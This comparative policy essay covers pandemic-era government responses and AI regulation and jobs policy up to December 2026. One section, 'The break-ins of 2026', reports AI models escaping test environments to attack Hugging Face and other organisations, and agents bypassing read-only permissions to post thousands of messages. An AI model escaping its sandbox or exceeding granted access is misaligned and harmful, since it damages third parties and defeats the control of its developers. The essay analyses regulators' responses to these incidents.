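Sharing power did not visibly slow European democracies in the first weeks of the pandemic. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, compared 26 of them and found that neither winner-takes-all elections nor the number of parties in government helped explain how strict their containment policies were in the spring of 2020. Nobody knew which milder policies might work, and voters rallied to whoever was in office, so opposition parties and coalition partners had little to gain from objecting. Denmark's minority government announced a shutdown on 11 March, two weeks after the country's first case. Boris Johnson, with a majority of 80 seats, could have acted as quickly but waited until 23 March.

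Party politics again affected government responses in later waves. Between October 2020 and May 2021, governments divided among more parties adopted less strict measures, while governments that faced a divided opposition adopted stricter ones. By then people disagreed about how much harm the restrictions did and who bore it. This fits veto-player theory, in which agreement is easy when a shock hurts everyone but not when it hurts people unequally.

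Dividing power between levels of government may even have helped. The political scientist Olga Shvetsova and colleagues collected national and regional policies in 75 countries and found that citizens of democratic federations had more layers of protection than citizens of unitary states (summarised in Micale (2022), *Research suggests the strength of democracy in times of crisis*). Shvetsova attributes this to redundancy. If a national government has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a threat and acting, and a state government independently has the same chance, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one acts.

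In Brazil, state governors imposed restrictions that President Jair Bolsonaro opposed, and the supreme court upheld their power to do so. The United States never had a national stay-at-home order, but most governors issued their own. This redundancy works less well when both levels of government rely on the same information or are run by the same party, and it doesn't help people in a state where both fail to act. An earlier paper from the same project, *Institutional Origins of Protective COVID-19 Public Health Policy Responses* (2020), more cautiously describes the effect of federalism as positive but less uniform than that of democracy.

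### Getting money to people

Lockdowns stopped the pay of millions of people, and governments then had to get money to them. Germany already had a scheme for this, called *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work. A firm that is short of work cuts hours instead of staff, and the federal employment agency replaces 60 per cent of the take-home pay that workers lose, or 67 per cent for parents. A worker without children who normally takes home €2,000 a month and whose hours are halved would get about €1,000 from the employer and €600 from the agency. The employer pays both amounts together and claims the agency's share back.

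About 1.5 million people were on short-time work at the peak of the financial crisis in 2009, so firms, works councils and the agency knew the procedure. In March 2020 the coalition parties agreed to relax the entry rules, much as an earlier government had done in 2009. Parliament passed the law five days later, and the new rules applied from the start of the month. By April almost six million people were on the scheme.

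Britain and the United States decided nearly as fast but had more to build.

| Scheme | Decision in 2020 | When money arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, short-time work | Law passed on 13 March | With March wages, which firms then claimed back |
| Britain, furlough | Announced on 20 March | Firms could claim from 20 April and had the money about a week later |
| United States, one-off payments | Law signed on 27 March | From mid-April for people whose bank details the tax office had |
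| United States, extra $600 a week for the unemployed | Same law | After about 25 days in the average state |
| United States, benefits for the self-employed | Same law | After about 38 days in the average state |

The two American unemployment figures come from the Labor Department's inspector general. Congress passed a package worth about $2 trillion in just over a week, which is fast for a system with so many vetoes. The delays came afterwards, in state unemployment offices with too few staff and very old software. Congress chose a flat $600 partly because many of those offices' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage, so most recipients got more than they had earned. The rush also let criminals claim benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraud in unemployment benefits during the pandemic cost between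 $100 billion and $135 billion.

Britain could open its new furlough scheme in a month because the scheme used the tax authority's payroll records, which employers had been updating every payday since 2013. It paid 80 per cent of wages, up to £2,500 a month, and covered 8.9 million jobs at its peak in May. Help was harder to get for people without the right payroll records. The scheme at first excluded anyone who had joined a payroll after 28 February, and the self-employed could not apply for their separate grants until 13 May.

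The speed of payment therefore depended mostly on whether the state already had a list of the right people and a way to pay them. Even within the United States, one law created a tax payment that arrived in under three weeks and a new benefit that took more than five. An old scheme can still be slow if too many offices handle each claim. Italy had used wage subsidies for decades, but claims from many small firms had to pass through regional governments and then the national social insurance agency, and some workers were still waiting for payment in May or June. An existing scheme also helps little if employers don't know about it. About half the American states had their own version of short-time work in 2020, but few employers had heard of it.

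Short-time work suits jobs that will come back. If a firm will never need the workers again, the scheme only postpones their dismissal and may keep them from looking for other work. Britain closed its furlough scheme in September 2021 and kept no permanent version, so a future government would have to decide on a new scheme and build it, although the payroll records remain.

### Emergency powers and their limits

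Acting within days usually meant letting ministers rule by order. Parliaments' two main safeguards were an end date for these powers and a duty on ministers to return for approval. The Danish parliament unanimously gave the government wide powers in a single day, 12 March 2020, and set them to expire on 1 March 2021. Because of the expiry date, parliament had to hold a proper debate about what should replace them. The government's first draft would have allowed compulsory vaccination in some cases, and protesters banged pots outside parliament for days. The law that passed in February 2021 dropped the vaccination provision and let a parliamentary committee block major restrictions.

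The Swiss government took emergency powers in March 2020, but under Swiss law such orders lapse after six months unless the government sends parliament a bill. Parliament passed a Covid-19 Act that September and put it into force immediately. Opponents then collected enough signatures to call a referendum. Voters approved the act in June 2021 with 60 per cent of the vote, and approved later amendments in two further referendums with about 62 per cent each time. Few governments have better evidence that the public accepted their emergency measures, and the votes did not delay the measures because they were held after the measures took effect.

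Review was weaker in Britain. The Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and a vote every six months, but ministers based most lockdown rules on a public health law from 1984 that let them act first and seek approval later. The first national lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. After a revolt by its own backbenchers that September, the government promised to hold votes on major national rules before they took effect, wherever possible. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government obtained powers with no end date in March 2020. Parliament withdrew them in June but made it easier to declare a health emergency, and in May 2022 the government declared another kind of emergency, citing the war in Ukraine.

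Broad support does not guarantee that a hurried order is legal. In November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, ordered farmers to kill all of the country's roughly 15 million mink after a mutated virus spread from them to people. The government had no legal authority over healthy mink outside the infected zones. The agriculture minister resigned within two weeks, and parliament had to pass a law to authorize the cull retroactively. In 2022 an official inquiry called Frederiksen's statements grossly misleading, and a party that supported the government forced an early election over the affair, in which Frederiksen's party won the most seats.

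### Trust and compliance

Carl Frey and colleagues, writing for VoxEU in 2020, found that autocracies had imposed stricter lockdowns but that democracies had reduced travel and movement more. People in democracies may have been more willing to follow the rules, but those in rich democracies were also more likely to have jobs they could do from home, and many stayed in because they were afraid of the virus.

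Trust seems to have had two different effects. Chiplunkar and Das found that democracies whose citizens trusted the government tightened restrictions more, while Plümper and Neumayer found that countries where people trusted each other had milder rules in the later waves. Both findings are plausible, since a trusted government can ask for more and people who trust each other need fewer orders. Chen and colleagues add that governments in high-trust countries followed the local culture more closely. Sweden and Switzerland, which are individualistic, held back, while Taiwan and Vietnam moved early.

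Leaders could lose this trust quickly. In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had driven across England during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London were already surveying tens of thousands of people about the pandemic. Their surveys showed that confidence in the government's handling of it dropped sharply in England over the following days, with no comparable drop in confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments. Approval ratings from that spring are a poor measure of consent, because most European incumbents gained support regardless of what they did.

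By 2022, opposition to pandemic restrictions was organised in several democracies. Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki (2022) argue that democratic governments met more resistance to restrictions than autocracies did, and cite the lorry drivers who blocked central Ottawa that winter over a vaccine mandate. Some of that difference must come from policing, since police in Beijing would have ended such a blockade before it reached the three weeks it lasted in Ottawa. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, invoked emergency powers on 14 February and revoked them nine days later. The law required a public inquiry, which found that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that it had not.

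### China's exit from zero-COVID

China was slow to acknowledge the outbreak but then acted very fast. Wuhan's police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials did not publicly confirm that it spread between people until 20 January. Three days later the government sealed off the city of 11 million. For the next two years its policy of eliminating every outbreak, known as zero-COVID, kept recorded deaths very low and let most people live fairly normally. The policy was popular, and state media presented it as proof that China's political system was better.

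China's zero-COVID policy became much harder to sustain in 2022, when the Omicron variant spread faster than officials could trace it. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown that spring, and some ran short of food. The government could have used the time it had gained to vaccinate the elderly, but by late November only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had had a booster. An outbreak threatened local officials' careers much more than a low vaccination rate did. Xi Jinping had also associated himself with the policy, and he defended it again at the party congress in October.

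China's zero-Covid policy ended within weeks in late 2022. The government loosened some rules on 11 November. On 24 November a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, where many residents had been under lockdown for more than three months, and crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the restrictions. Some called for Xi to step down, which almost never happens in public. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. Infections were already at record levels and local governments were running out of money for testing, so the protests may only have made this happen sooner.

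Hospitals had little time to prepare for the midwinter wave that followed. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths between 8 December and 12 January. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. The true figure is uncertain, but the official count excludes deaths at home.

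Other governments that had tried to eliminate the virus gave up about a year before China did. New Zealand announced the change in October 2021 and moved to a new system in December, after most adults had had two doses of vaccine. Vietnam, a single-party state like China, dropped the policy that October after a severe outbreak in Ho Chi Minh City, so authoritarian rule alone does not explain why China kept it longer. Vietnam's leaders shared power more widely and none had staked their reputation on the policy to the same degree, but they also had less money and weaker means of enforcing it.

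## Rules on AI risk and deployment, 2021 to December 2026

Early in the pandemic, a government could close every school with one order. Rules on AI take longer to write because officials have to define which systems a rule covers, decide what companies must do, and find people who can check that they do it. Governments also started at different times because they disagreed about how serious the problem was. The table measures time from the first public proposal or promise of a rule. The figures in brackets show months from that proposal or promise in the "decision" column, and months from the binding decision in the "took effect" column.

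| Rule | First proposed or promised | Binding decision | Took effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 (37) | August 2025 (14), enforceable August 2026 (26) | In force |
| EU, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 (37) | Not yet; due December 2027 (42) and August 2028 (50) | Postponed |
| EU, amendment postponing those duties | November 2025 | By July 2026 (8) | July 2026 (0) | In force |
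| China, generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 (3) | August 2023 (1) | In force |
| China, labelling of AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 (6) | September 2025 (6) | In force |
| United States, Biden's executive order | July 2023 | October 2023 (3) | January 2024 (3) | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, law on the largest models | February 2024 | September 2025 (20) | January 2026 (3) | In force |
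| South Korea, AI Basic Act | July 2020 | December 2024 (53) | January 2026 (13) | In force, fines suspended at first |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | August 2024 | May 2025 (10) | September 2025 (3) | In force, no penalties |
| Britain, AI bill | July 2024 | None after 28 months | | No bill published |
| Switzerland, binding AI rules | November 2023 | None after 36 months | | Consultation due spring 2027 |

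The starting points are only roughly comparable. China's count starts with a draft that regulators published after private work that outsiders cannot date. South Korea's starts with a bill from an ordinary member of its parliament. Starting the EU's count at its white paper of February 2020 would add 14 months.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law, with duties that depended on a system's purpose. It would ban a few uses, such as certain forms of social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. National ministers agreed on their position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single purpose. The Commission's draft had no rules for the models behind such products, and the European Parliament added some in June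 2023.

That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves. Most EU laws need the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The three countries together have nearly half the population, and a blocking minority needs at least four states, so they needed only one more government to stop the law. In December they accepted binding rules, with the heaviest duties for the makers of the largest models.

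The Act then took effect in stages. Makers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines. 高 (2026) sets out these powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

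The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on the same day. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many national authorities. Denmark had passed its national law by May 2025, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and an amending law took effect in late July 2026, days before the duties were due to start. They now begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

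The institutions that needed 37 months to pass the Act changed it in about eight. Tsebelis's model explains the difference fairly well. In 2021, doing nothing was tolerable for most governments. By early 2026, this meant applying rules that companies could not yet follow and most states could not enforce. Nearly everyone with a vote preferred a delay, although digital-rights groups objected. The Act has survived a European election and a new Commission, but its largest part still does not apply to anyone.

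The same amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generated large numbers of such images around New Year 2026. The ban became law within about seven months and took effect on 2 December. Few politicians wanted to defend the practice, and nobody had to write a technical standard first.

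### China's rules and its missing general law

China's regulators have written rules for one kind of service at a time. They covered recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and deepfakes in January 2023. On 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration published a draft on generative AI. It and six other agencies issued the final measures on 13 July, effective 15 August. Existing laws let the agencies do this without a vote in the legislature.

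They still had to listen to objections. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the internet. The final version calls for effective measures to improve the data, exempts systems not offered to the Chinese public, and drops the draft's specific fines.

A month was enough for implementation partly because the procedures already existed. Providers whose services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and enter a register that regulators had opened in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Under a 2024 technical document, providers are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, sample at least 1,000 of them, and get acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time, where "acceptable" mostly means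 lawful and politically safe.

Labelling rules are the closest comparison between China and the EU. Both now require a visible notice on certain AI-generated content and a hidden mark that software can read. China went from a published draft to rules in force in 12 months. The EU's rules, which were part of the AI Act, took more than five years. Providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden mark.

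China has made much less progress on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. China still had no such law in January 2026, when an amended Cybersecurity Law took effect with one short article on AI. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress has to pass a statute, but the party controls that body, so a formal veto is a poor explanation for the delay. More probably, the leaders had not settled which ministry should be in charge or how much to demand of companies that they wanted to catch up with American ones. The long delay over state-sector layoffs was not caused by a formal veto either.

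### The United States: a fast order and a fast reversal

An American president acted as quickly as Chinese regulators. Joe Biden said in July 2023 that he was preparing an executive order on AI and signed it on 30 October. The order used a 1950 defence law to make companies report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that no model was then known to have reached. Congress had no part in the order, so Donald Trump could revoke it alone. He did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

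Congress has passed narrow rules. In May 2025 Trump signed a law that requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a complaint. The House of Representatives had passed it 409 to 2. Broader bills would also need both chambers and the president to agree, and they disagree about most other AI policy.

State governments filled some of the gap. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a milder one that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024, with duties for anyone using AI to help make decisions about jobs, loans or housing. Its legislators postponed it before it took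 effect, much as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

Trump's administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Because bills can be blocked at many points, Congress has neither passed a national AI law nor overridden the states' laws.

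The mood in Washington changed in September 2026 after a run of alarming incidents. Introducing the panel discussion *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix said representatives were "putting out bills rapidly". Trump, meanwhile, rejected the idea of global AI rules, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026).

### Britain's promised bill

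Britain has faced the fewest obstacles of any democracy in the table. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The party won the election that July with a working majority of 180, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. By convention, the House of Lords does not block a manifesto promise.

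The ban on deepfakes became law in 2025. The other half of the same sentence was already weaker by 17 July 2024, when the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Early in 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to align with the new Trump administration. That summer they decided to make it part of a larger bill that would also settle the copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the government preferred to change the rules sector by sector and to let firms test products under relaxed regulation.

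Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings. Pressure for a law grew in September. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a different law that would ban the most dangerous uses, create a single new regulator, and place more responsibility on developers, who can now pass much of their liability to the organisations that use their systems.

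Narayan argued that Britain lacked the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed books risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also does not apply to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

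On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's account of the session, he proposes a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Members would agree to keep AI under human control, make developers open about risks and incidents, let independent experts check developers' work, and keep the technology from people who would misuse it. Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

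The statement does not mention an AI bill. When MPs asked about one, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first and gave no timetable, although he accepted that some safeguards might have to start before the G20 summit of November 2027 (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). According to the same article, the government replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, six days late. However, a joint letter dated 1 December and published by Open Rights Group (2026) includes a complaint that no reply had yet appeared.

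The G20 works by consensus, so by making a British bill wait for G20 agreement, Burnham has in effect chosen to give other governments a veto that the British constitution does not require. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that his plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

Britain has a case for waiting to legislate, because the leading developers are American and a British law could do little about what they build in California. The EU has much the same problem, but it applied its rules to any company that sells a model in the EU.

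### Switzerland's long timetable

The Swiss government asked its officials in November 2023 to review the options for regulating AI. In February 2025 it decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty about human rights and democracy, and to have the necessary laws drafted by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 it announced that the consultation on the binding measures would begin in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*.

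No one has formally blocked the Swiss draft yet, but it still faces the usual hurdles, including a referendum if opponents collect 50,000 signatures. The government has kept its plans modest from the start, perhaps with those hurdles in mind. General rules would cover only matters that affect fundamental rights, such as privacy, transparency and discrimination. Other legal changes would be specific to individual sectors, and guidelines and industry codes would be voluntary. On the usual Swiss timetable, the binding rules are unlikely to take effect before 2029.

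Neither Switzerland nor Britain has an AI law. Switzerland is a few months behind its published plan. Britain's legislative process is shorter, but it has set no date to begin.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea has two large parties, one legislative chamber and a president who can veto bills. Members of its parliament began proposing AI laws in 2020. The bills stalled in committee, where one dispute was over a clause that would have let companies release products first and face rules later, and they lapsed when the parliament's term ended in May 2024. The next parliament merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 of 264 votes. Twelve days earlier, it had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The act still took effect on schedule in January 2026, under a president from the party opposed to Yoon's, which is a clearer test of durability than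 most of the other rules have passed.

Japan's government had no majority in the lower house when it submitted its AI bill in February 2025, but the bill passed three months later with opposition votes. It sets up an AI headquarters under the prime minister and lets officials investigate harmful cases and publish advice, but it contains no fines. The act costs companies almost nothing, so parties had little to disagree about.

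### What the rules require, and who checks

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | All makers, with more duties for models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the largest, risk assessment, security and incident reports | Up to 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI | Services open to the Chinese public | Security assessment, registration, control of content | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
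| California | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans for the biggest firms, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| South Korea | High-impact uses, generative AI, the largest models | Risk management, human oversight, labels | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended for at least a year |
| Japan | Nobody in particular | Cooperation with government policy | None |

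The broader and stricter rules generally took longer. The EU's law covers subjects from exam marking to biological weapons, and its fines could reach billions of euros for the largest companies. China's quick measures covered one type of service. California's first bill failed because it created liability, and the second passed after its sponsor removed the liability provisions. Scope doesn't explain why Britain has produced no bill, since the rules it promised concerned only a handful of companies.

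China's rules also have the longest record of enforcement. Regulators said they had acted against more than 3,500 AI products during the first stage of a 2025 campaign. Their targets were mostly face-swapping tools, unregistered services and unlabelled content. This is evidence that the state can police what people see, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a dangerous model.

The EU has strong AI law but few staff to enforce it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Britain has more capacity but weaker legal powers. Its AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public bodies in the field, and the last Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence, but the institute depends on companies agreeing to share their models.

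### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These events were sudden, unlike the slow changes in hiring or lending, so they tested how governments respond after something has gone wrong.

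The EU was the only authority in the table with a new law aimed at the developers and strong powers to enforce it, and it got those powers by luck a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission then moved in steps:

- On 7 September it said it was looking into an earlier incident. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents with permission only to read a German developers' website had got round the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)).
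- By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.
- In early December it was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

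The Commission had thus taken about five months to come close to opening a formal case, and a fine would take longer. It needed no member state's permission for these steps, but the obstacle was the wording of the AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the drafters had in mind a company that deliberately tries out its product on real users, and a model that escapes from a laboratory is harder to classify. The Commission may argue instead that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. In October, lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covers such research.

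The companies were in the United States, which had the weakest rules. Senator Josh Hawley pressed OpenAI for answers in September, and other members of Congress drafted bills. Biden's order might not have helped much even if it had survived, because it required test results but not general incident reporting. California requires incident reports, but its law covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody may well fall into neither category. Legislators had narrowed the law to get it passed, so it may have missed the first serious case.

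By early October, reports had appeared of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States, and Narayan was still arguing against a bill. Britain acted after an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits. Burnham said on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not finished. He ordered a review of every department's defences and promised to pass a cyber security bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government had first announced that bill in July 2024. It requires the victims of an attack to report it, so it would not have made OpenAI tell anyone what its models had done.

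The Chinese technology company Alibaba had reported a similar incident. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cyber incidents to regulators within hours, a shorter deadline than most democracies set. Because those reports are not public, outsiders cannot check whether or when officials responded to the Alibaba incident.

### Is China fast and are democracies slow?

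China was clearly faster where its regulators could act under existing laws. The labelling rules are the best evidence, because Europe adopted similar rules but took five times as long. But Biden's order took three months, the same as China's generative AI measures, and Japan passed a statute in ten months. The EU, South Korea and Japan are also ahead of China on general AI laws. In this small group, whether a government used an order or a statute predicts its speed better than its type of regime does.

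In the democracies, the same choice also affected how long the rules lasted. Biden's order ended on the first day of a new presidency, while the Korean statute, which took longer to pass, survived an impeachment and a change of party. China's rules have lasted too, but as with the layoffs, that is little evidence of whether people consent to them.

Majoritarian democracies have been surprisingly slow to adopt binding AI rules. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. Australia's government proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in September 2024 and dropped the idea in December 2025, although Labor had won a large majority in the lower house that May. Labor lacked a majority in the Senate, and Canada's Liberals governed without a majority, so neither government was quite as free to legislate as Britain's.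 Britain, Canada and Australia host few of the leading AI developers, and their governments were anxious not to deter investment. A cabinet that can pass a law in any session may also see little harm in waiting for the next one. The EU could not delay as safely in December 2023, because a failed negotiation would have run into the 2024 European election.

Waiting can be sensible when a technology changes this fast. The EU's first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and its high-risk duties were due before anyone was ready for them. A government that waited could have learned from both mistakes and written a better law. Britain has so far used the time to change its mind about what its law should cover. If it delays its bill until the G20 summit of November 2027, the decision lag will reach 40 months, three more than the EU took with 27 governments and a parliament involved.

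## Jobs policy for AI in 2026: Norway, Denmark, China, the United States and Britain

Norway's government signed an agreement with unions and employers on 2 October 2026. China's State Council dated its guidelines 16 October, and American senators introduced a bill on 23 October. All three concern workers whose jobs AI may change or replace. Widespread unemployment from AI had not yet appeared (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*), so these measures show how governments prepare for a shock rather than how they react to one. By early December none of them had created a payment that a displaced worker could claim.

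### How many jobs are missing

The main sign of trouble in the United States is slow hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation led by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, found that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

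The size of that gap depends on the trend. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose steeply, so hiring would probably have slowed even without AI. April 2023 was also only five months after ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to have replaced many office workers.

Comparisons between firms are more convincing. In 2025 the economists Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger compared American firms that had begun recruiting people to integrate generative AI with firms that had not. Junior employment fell in the first group relative to the second, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing.

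Denmark's central bank similarly found that Danish firms that adopt AI hire fewer people, but it found no clear effect on total employment. Hiring can fall with little change in employment. Suppose a firm has 100 staff, and 20 normally leave and 20 join each year. If it hires only 16, four fewer people get jobs there, but it still employs 100 people if nervous staff stay put and only 16 leave. If 20 leave as usual, it shrinks to 96, a change small enough to be hard to distinguish from ordinary business fluctuations.

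In an earlier Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. But the study covered people in work, so it provides little evidence about those still looking for a job, and AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024.

A hiring shortfall is also hard for a government to see, because employers do not file redundancy notices for jobs they never advertised. A graduate who cannot find office work may take a job in a café or stay at university, and then does not count as unemployed.

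### Norway's letter of intent

Four union federations and four employers' organisations signed the Norwegian agreement with the government, and it runs until the end of 2029. According to Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026), the parties will cooperate on raising productivity, training employees, and preventing exclusion and worse working conditions. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Regjeringen og arbeidslivet inngår KI-avtale* announced it in advance as a letter of intent (*intensjonsavtale*). The agreement sets up a process for finding measures but does not yet set any.

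Håbrekke (2026), in *Spillereglene i norsk arbeidsliv må gjelde for tek-gigantene òg*, asked Henriette Jevnaker, deputy leader of LO, the largest union federation, how the agreement would protect the occupations most exposed to AI. Jevnaker replied that it was too early to name concrete measures. A coordination group is responsible for that work. Digi.no's *Ny arbeidslivsavtale om KI* (2026) explains that the group includes the signatories, state agencies and researchers. The digitalisation ministry runs the group's secretariat.

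The binding obligations come from older rules. The Working Environment Act already makes larger employers consult their staff, and Norwegian unions and employers signed their first agreement on computers at work in 1975. Employers do not always comply. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, the federation of professional associations, one in four people with higher education said that union representatives were not involved when their workplace introduced AI (cited in Bevanger, 2026, *Tripartite “superpower” to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*).

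A vague agreement can still matter, as the Wassenaar agreement did in the Netherlands. But each side gave something up in the Dutch agreement, and nobody in Norway has done that yet.

Norway's own history gives a less encouraging precedent. In October 2001 the government, unions and employers signed a letter of intent on "inclusive working life", which aimed to cut sick leave by a fifth. Governments of the left and right have renewed it ever since, but in 2024 sick leave was still about as high as in 2001.

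Strictly speaking, Norway's decision lag has not ended, because a letter of intent is not a binding decision. But the country has gained a forum where employers, unions and ministers already meet. In an emergency that could save months, as it did for Austria in 1975.

### China's guidelines

China's leaders raised AI's effect on employment early, calling for a response in party and government guidelines of September 2024 (Zhou 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate policy document (Hunan provincial government 2026, *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs*). The government issued the document in October, about 25 months after first mentioning the problem and almost nine months after the promise.

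They contain 18 tasks in six areas, which Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises. Most concern creating jobs, training people and collecting better data. The full text, in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026), shows how much the force of the wording varies:

| Measure | Who must act | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Job-risk assessment of AI projects that need market-access review and could cause large job losses | Officials reviewing the project | An instruction |
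| The same assessment for other AI projects | Officials | As local conditions suggest |
| Advance notice to affected workers and help in changing jobs, during an "unemployment buffer period" | Employers | Encouraged |
| Caution about the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials and employers | A general principle |
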